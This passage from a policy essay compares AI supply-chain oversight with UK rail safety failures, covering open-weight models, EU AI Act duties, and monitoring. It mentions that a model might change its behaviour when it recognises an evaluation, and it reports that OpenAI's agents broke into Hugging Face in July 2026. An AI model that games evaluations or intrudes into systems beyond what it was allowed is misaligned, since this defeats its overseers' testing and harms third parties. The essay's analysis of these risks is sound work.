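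Railtrack struggled to keep track of about 2,000 firms. Barrett and colleagues write of millions of deployers using general-purpose AI, too many for any developer to visit. Automatic monitoring could cover many more customers than human inspectors can, but Schnurr points out that even a developer with few customers may see little of how they use its system.

Open-weight models weaken the comparison further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can download them. The developer may never learn who is using the model, may have no contract with them beyond a licence, and cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a supplier and a user who have never been in contact could make such an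 agreement. Article 53 exempts many open models from its documentation duties, but not those that pose the greatest risks.

A model is also harder to inspect than a rail. Engineers had trouble measuring cracks in 2000, but they knew what a crack was and why it was dangerous, and the rail did not behave differently during a test. A model might adjust its behaviour if it recognised an evaluation, which was one of the objections to Google DeepMind's safety case. A good result might then be less informative than the "untestable" reading at Welham Green, which was at least a warning.

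In other ways an AI service is easier to control. A company can record every request and answer, test the live system at any hour, and switch off one function without sending workers onto a railway line. It can also correct a fault for all its customers at once, though the hospital example shows that an update can spread a problem just as quickly. An AI agent may also do its damage before anyone has read the first alert, whereas the companies at Hatfield had almost 21 months between the first report of fatigue and the derailment.

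Some of the most powerful AI systems are much less divided between companies. A large developer may train a model, build the product around it, monitor it and use it for its own work. Google DeepMind's safety case covered that kind of use, where its assumptions about oversight were more reasonable than at RobotCorp. For these systems, Grayrigg is a better railway comparison than Hatfield, because Network Rail employed the inspectors there and still missed an inspection.

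In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California is now suing OpenAI. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the case as a test of how well existing law can deal with harm caused by AI agents. The case may be a poor test of how to divide responsibility along a supply chain, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents.
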